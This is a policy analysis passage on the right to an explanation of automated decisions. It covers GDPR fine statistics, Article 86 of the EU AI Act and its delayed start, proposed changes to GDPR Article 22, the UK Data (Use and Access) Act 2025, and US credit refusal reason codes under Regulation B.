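The cyber risk firm Alliance Risk counted 2,879 enforcement actions under the GDPR between May 2018 and May 2026, with announced fines of about €7.1 billion. According to PPC Land's *Eight years of GDPR* (2026), the firm found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, about €2.8 billion of that, close to 40%.

Six fines make up the whole amount:

| Company | Fine | Status in May 2026 |
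|---|---|---|
| Meta | €1.2 billion | under appeal |
| Amazon | €746 million | annulled |
| TikTok | €530 million | under appeal |
| Meta | €265 million | under appeal |
| Meta | €91 million | under appeal |
| OpenAI | €15 million | annulled |

The 40% therefore reflects a few very large penalties and does not mean that two in five companies escape their fines. None of those penalties was for failing to explain an automated decision. Neither annulment cleared the company. A Luxembourg court accepted that Amazon had broken the law but found that the regulator had not examined whether Amazon was negligent, and sent the case back. A court in Rome annulled the fine on OpenAI because the Irish authority should have handled the case.

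For large fines, though, 40% is probably too low. The list omits WhatsApp's €225 million fine and Uber's €290 million fine of 2024, which PPC Land described as still contested in August 2026. Business Recorder (2026) reported in February that the Court of Justice had backed WhatsApp in its challenge. Including these two fines raises the share to about 47%. Adding Uber's €825 million fine, which came after the analysis and is under appeal, raises it above half.

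Appeals also delay payment. Business Recorder reports that the Irish authority has collected €17.5 million since 2020 out of more than €4 billion in fines on large technology companies, which is less than 0.5%. A company with good lawyers can therefore expect years to pass before it pays a large fine.

Even the total is uncertain. The law firm CMS, whose database supplied most of Alliance Risk's figures, puts it at about €6.11 billion in its *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026) and warns that there are probably many more cases than it records.

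### The figures that nobody collects

There appears to be no official count of how many people in the EU ask for an explanation of an automated decision, how many receive one, or how many decisions organisations reverse as a result. In Custers and Heijne's survey, 48% of the authorities had no separate statistics even on complaints about the right of access. Among those that did, only Malta and Spain mentioned complaints about automated decisions, and each mentioned just one. Later annual reports give more figures on access, but a category that covers 34% of Irish complaints includes both people who wanted an explanation and people who wanted old emails from their employer.

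Official evaluations of the GDPR have not supplied the missing evidence. In *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) reviewed research published up to March 2022 and called the evidence modest and scattered. They also criticised the European Commission for declaring the law an overall success after two years on the basis of a public awareness survey and figures on the authorities' activity. Neither source shows whether people got what they asked for. The court rulings that Metikoš and Ausloos examined cannot show this either, because they involve only people who pursued their cases to a ruling.

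Organisations already hold much of the missing information. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 applications in a year. Two hundred applicants ask why, 150 receive an individual explanation, 60 contest the refusal and the lender reverses 15. The lender could truthfully advertise that it reverses a quarter of contested refusals, even though only 0.15% of refused applicants benefited. To interpret these percentages, a regulator would need all five numbers and a check on a sample of the 9,800 people who never asked, to estimate how many of them were also wrongly refused.

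## Other laws and the attempt to rewrite Article 22

The GDPR's right to an explanation has three main gaps. It does not cover decisions in which an employee genuinely took part, its wording is vague about what an explanation must contain, and authorities seldom fine companies that ignore it. The Consumer Credit Directive closes the first gap for borrowers, and the Platform Work Directive closes it for platform workers. Neither covers job applicants at ordinary employers, students or people claiming benefits, who must rely on the EU's AI Act instead.

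### What Article 86 of the AI Act grants

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Most of it regulates AI systems before they affect anyone, through testing, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission's original proposal contained no right to an explanation. According to *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an article from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, the Commission relied on these precautions to reduce wrong decisions and left people to seek redress under existing law. Negotiators later added the right as Article 86, and it attracted little discussion.

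A person can use it under three conditions:

- An organisation has taken a decision about them on the basis of an AI system's output.
- The system is on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. These include hiring and managing workers, university admissions and marking, credit scoring, and deciding who receives public benefits. (Critical infrastructure is on the list too, but Article 86 excludes it.)
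- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The word "solely" does not appear, so an employee's involvement does not defeat the right.

The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The Act does not define these elements. The employer whose recruiter read only the top 20 of 400 applications would have to tell the applicant ranked 350th that software had ranked her, why it had ranked her so low, and that nobody had opened her file. The applicant ranked 12th, whom the recruiter rejected after reading his CV, should also learn the recruiter's main reasons, because the "decision taken" is the employer's, not the software's. That reading fits the text, but a court could decide that the employer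 only has to explain how it used the ranking.

Article 86(3) of the AI Act limits the right to an explanation to cases where EU law does not already provide one. A borrower would therefore normally use the Consumer Credit Directive, and someone refused by software alone would use the GDPR. Article 86 covers the remaining cases, mostly in ordinary workplaces, education and public benefits.

### Whether it adds much

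Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, argues that Article 86 adds little after the judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Nearly every AI decision about a particular person uses personal data, so the GDPR applies and already requires an explanation of the result. Article 86 mainly adds an explanation of the AI system's role. Radtke thinks this could still matter where several systems interact, since it might help someone bring a product liability claim.

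The point about personal data is sound, but Radtke's conclusion that the two rights cover almost the same cases does not account for the GDPR's requirement that a decision be "solely" automated. The applicant ranked 12th has no right under the GDPR to an explanation of the logic if the recruiter genuinely considered him.

AlgoSoc gives more weight to this difference. Its example is a public body that uses software to select people for a fraud investigation but leaves the final decision to officials. Article 86 could also cover a decision based on anonymous data, to which the GDPR does not apply. People can also ask the organisation directly for an explanation, without starting legal proceedings.

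AlgoSoc also worried that companies would classify their own systems out of the high-risk category. Article 6(3) allows this for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. The danger is smaller for credit and hiring, because the same article treats any system on the list as high-risk if it profiles people, and scoring a borrower or ranking an applicant is profiling.

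A larger gap comes from the definition of an AI system, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Dutch student finance agency's three-factor risk score might well have fallen outside that definition. The students could then not have used Article 86 to learn why inspectors had visited their homes, although theirs is the kind of case AlgoSoc had in mind.

Enforcement is also weak. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of certain articles, but Article 86 is not one of them. Each member state must decide what penalty, if any, a refusal to explain should carry.

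### When the right begins

The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Parliament and the Council adopted an amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems in employment, education and credit to 2 December 2027.

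On a literal reading, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. The amendment delays only the first three sections of Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and set out the duties of those who make and use them, and Article 86 is in a later chapter on remedies.

An applicant who relied on it now would probably lose. The rule that makes a system "high-risk" is itself postponed, so an employer could argue that no such systems legally exist yet. The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. High-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules begin in December 2027, including any that employers use today, fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that date.

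The same provision could keep old systems outside Article 86 long after that date. A bank that installs a scoring model in November 2027 and never redesigns it would owe no explanation under the Act. Lenders retrain their models fairly often, and courts will have to decide which updates count as significant changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are changed.

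The delay also affects whether people know to ask for an explanation. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist in a decision about them. That duty would help the 380 applicants whose files nobody opened, but it has been postponed.

### The Commission's new Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed amending the GDPR, in a separate package. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with exceptions for contract, law and explicit consent. The proposal would drop the right and state that a significant decision may be fully automated "only where" one of those three cases applies.

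The proposal also changes the exception for contracts, so that a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. It gives "greater legal certainty" as the reason for both changes.

The existing law left some uncertainty about when automation is necessary. Under the regulators' 2018 guidelines, it is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. A lender with 5,000 applications a day can argue that its staff could not read them all. A lender with 40 a day can't make that argument, so it has to ask for explicit consent or employ someone to make the decisions. The proposal would let both lenders automate the decisions without explicit consent.

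In *Beyond Simplification*, the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) objected to both changes. It argued that the proposal replaces a prohibition with a permission, and that automation could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

The change to the necessity test matters more than the change of wording. A decision outside the three cases would be unlawful under either version, although courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might read a list of permitted uses more broadly. The new necessity test would change outcomes immediately. If it does not matter whether a person could have made the decision, almost any lender can call its decision necessary, because it cannot make a loan without deciding whether to lend.

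### Removal and return in the Council

The member states' governments first rejected the change, and the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, deleted it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) confirmed that this left Article 22 unchanged and urged governments not to reopen it. In March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the deletion but still called for the whole package to be rejected.

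The deletion lasted about two months. On 17 April, the Council presidency explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) that several governments had asked for a text on Article 22 after all. Its compromise restored the right not to be subject to automated decisions but kept, in a recital, the Commission's easier test for contracts. The draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept both elements, as well as the rights to human intervention, to give one's point of view and to contest the decision.

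This compromise gives the critics the wording they wanted, but the Commission still gets most of the practical effect it wanted, because a court could use the recital to interpret the vague word "necessary".

The Council agreed its negotiating position in October. White's report on it covers the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, but not Article 22, so the May draft is only a guide to what governments now want. Talks between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position. That may take a while, since its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

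None of these versions removes the duty to explain automated decisions. The easier test might lead to more explanations. A lender that now adds a nominal reviewer to stay outside Article 22 would have less reason to do so, and once it openly automated its refusals, it would owe applicants an explanation. But some applicants whose files an employee actually reads today would lose that review.

### Access requests made for another purpose

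Another part of the package could weaken the right to an explanation more. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Ola made much the same argument against its drivers and lost, but it might have won under the Commission's wording.

The Council's drafts are narrower because they require the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation. But the May draft added a worrying example to the recital, a request made with the intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". This presumably means obstructing a case rather than gathering evidence for one. An employer facing a lawsuit would have an incentive to argue that it covers both, and the worker would have to wait for an authority or court to reject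 that argument.

EDRi proposed adding a sentence stating that a request is not abusive merely because the person gives no reason for it or wants to check whether the processing is lawful. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Commission's proposal weakens workers' data rights.

The package also relaxes the duty to inform people in advance when the relationship is simple, such as that between a craftsman and his clients. It makes no such exception for automated decisions, so lenders would still have to give a general explanation.

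### The United Kingdom's more permissive rules

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as national law when it left the EU, and has since relaxed Article 22 further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, replaced the article with four new ones.

A British lender can now automate a refusal on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. Previously, the decision had to fall under one of three exceptions. Strict conditions still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

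People must still receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These minimum safeguards apply even when a statute authorises the decision, so in this respect the law is stronger than EU law. An exam regulator that automated grades today could not limit appeals to clerical errors, though it could still argue, as Ofqual did in 2020, that the grades were not fully automated.

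That argument now depends on whether there was "meaningful human involvement", a phrase the Act puts into law. The Act also requires controllers to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. This makes token reviewers harder to defend, but a decision with meaningful human involvement still falls outside the safeguards.

The Act requires "information" about the decision but does not specify how detailed it must be. British courts may consider *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but they do not have to follow it.

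In March 2026 the data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), published draft guidance on the new rules and invited comments until 29 May. The draft was for data protection officers, compliance staff and technical managers. The ICO planned to update its guide for the public "in due course", so people subject to automated decisions would have to wait longer for an explanation of their new rights.

### American refusal letters

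In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders in the United States to give refused applicants reasons. A federal rule, Regulation B, sets out the details. Within 30 days of receiving a completed application, the lender must either state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This applies whether software or a loan officer made the decision. Failure to reach the lender's minimum score is not an acceptable reason.

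Lenders that use scoring usually give each factor a code that stands for a short phrase in the letter. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may choose the codes for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of people who only just passed or of all applicants. Lenders may also use other methods.

The invented scorecard for phone contracts shows how the first method works. The woman in Linz scored 510 points and needed 600. Suppose everyone who just passed earned €3,000 a month. Half of them had lived at their current address for two years and missed no payments, and the other half had lived at theirs for five years and missed one payment.

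| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at address | 20 | 70 | −50 |
| Missed payments | −60 | −30 | −30 |
| Income | 50 | 60 | −10 |

An American letter might therefore list "length of residence", "delinquent credit obligations" and "income". Because the method uses an average, the lender cannot hide an applicant's missed payment by choosing to compare her with someone who also missed one. The lender can still affect the order of the reasons by choosing the other method.

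The letter gives the applicant less information than an EU agency must provide. The commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short or disclosing the points. It advises against listing more than four reasons, because a longer list is unlikely to help. An applicant who receives such a letter knows what to check, but not whether a correction would get her the contract.

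The great advantage of the US notice is that a rejected applicant receives the reasons, or at least a note that she can ask for them, without making an access request. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency, disclose the score it relied on and tell her how to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. The German consumer federation vzbv has been asking for much of this. Applicants can also sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and an individual can receive up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

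Research supports the letters more as a way of finding errors than as advice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) points out that a factor in a model does not correspond neatly to something a person can do. Someone who changes jobs to raise her income also shortens her time with her employer, which the same lender may count against her. In a field experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021) found that drawing borrowers' attention to their credit scores reduced late payments. That is encouraging, but the borrowers had not just been refused credit, and the experiment did not test reason codes on their own. Half a century after the duty began, there seems to be no good measure of how many refused applicants use the reasons to get a decision changed.

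Complex models make it harder to choose the codes. In 2022, the research organisation FinRegLab and Stanford researchers tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on credit models. Some tools reliably identified factors behind a refusal, but none was best for every model and purpose. The choice of tool can therefore affect which reasons an applicant is given.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated that lenders cannot use a model if it is too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders may not simply pick the nearest phrase from the sample form. For example, a bank that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

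In May 2025, under new leadership, the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, and lenders can no longer assume that its earlier positions reflect its policy. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because that duty comes from the statute and Regulation B rather than from guidance. Neither has an exception for models that the lender cannot explain.
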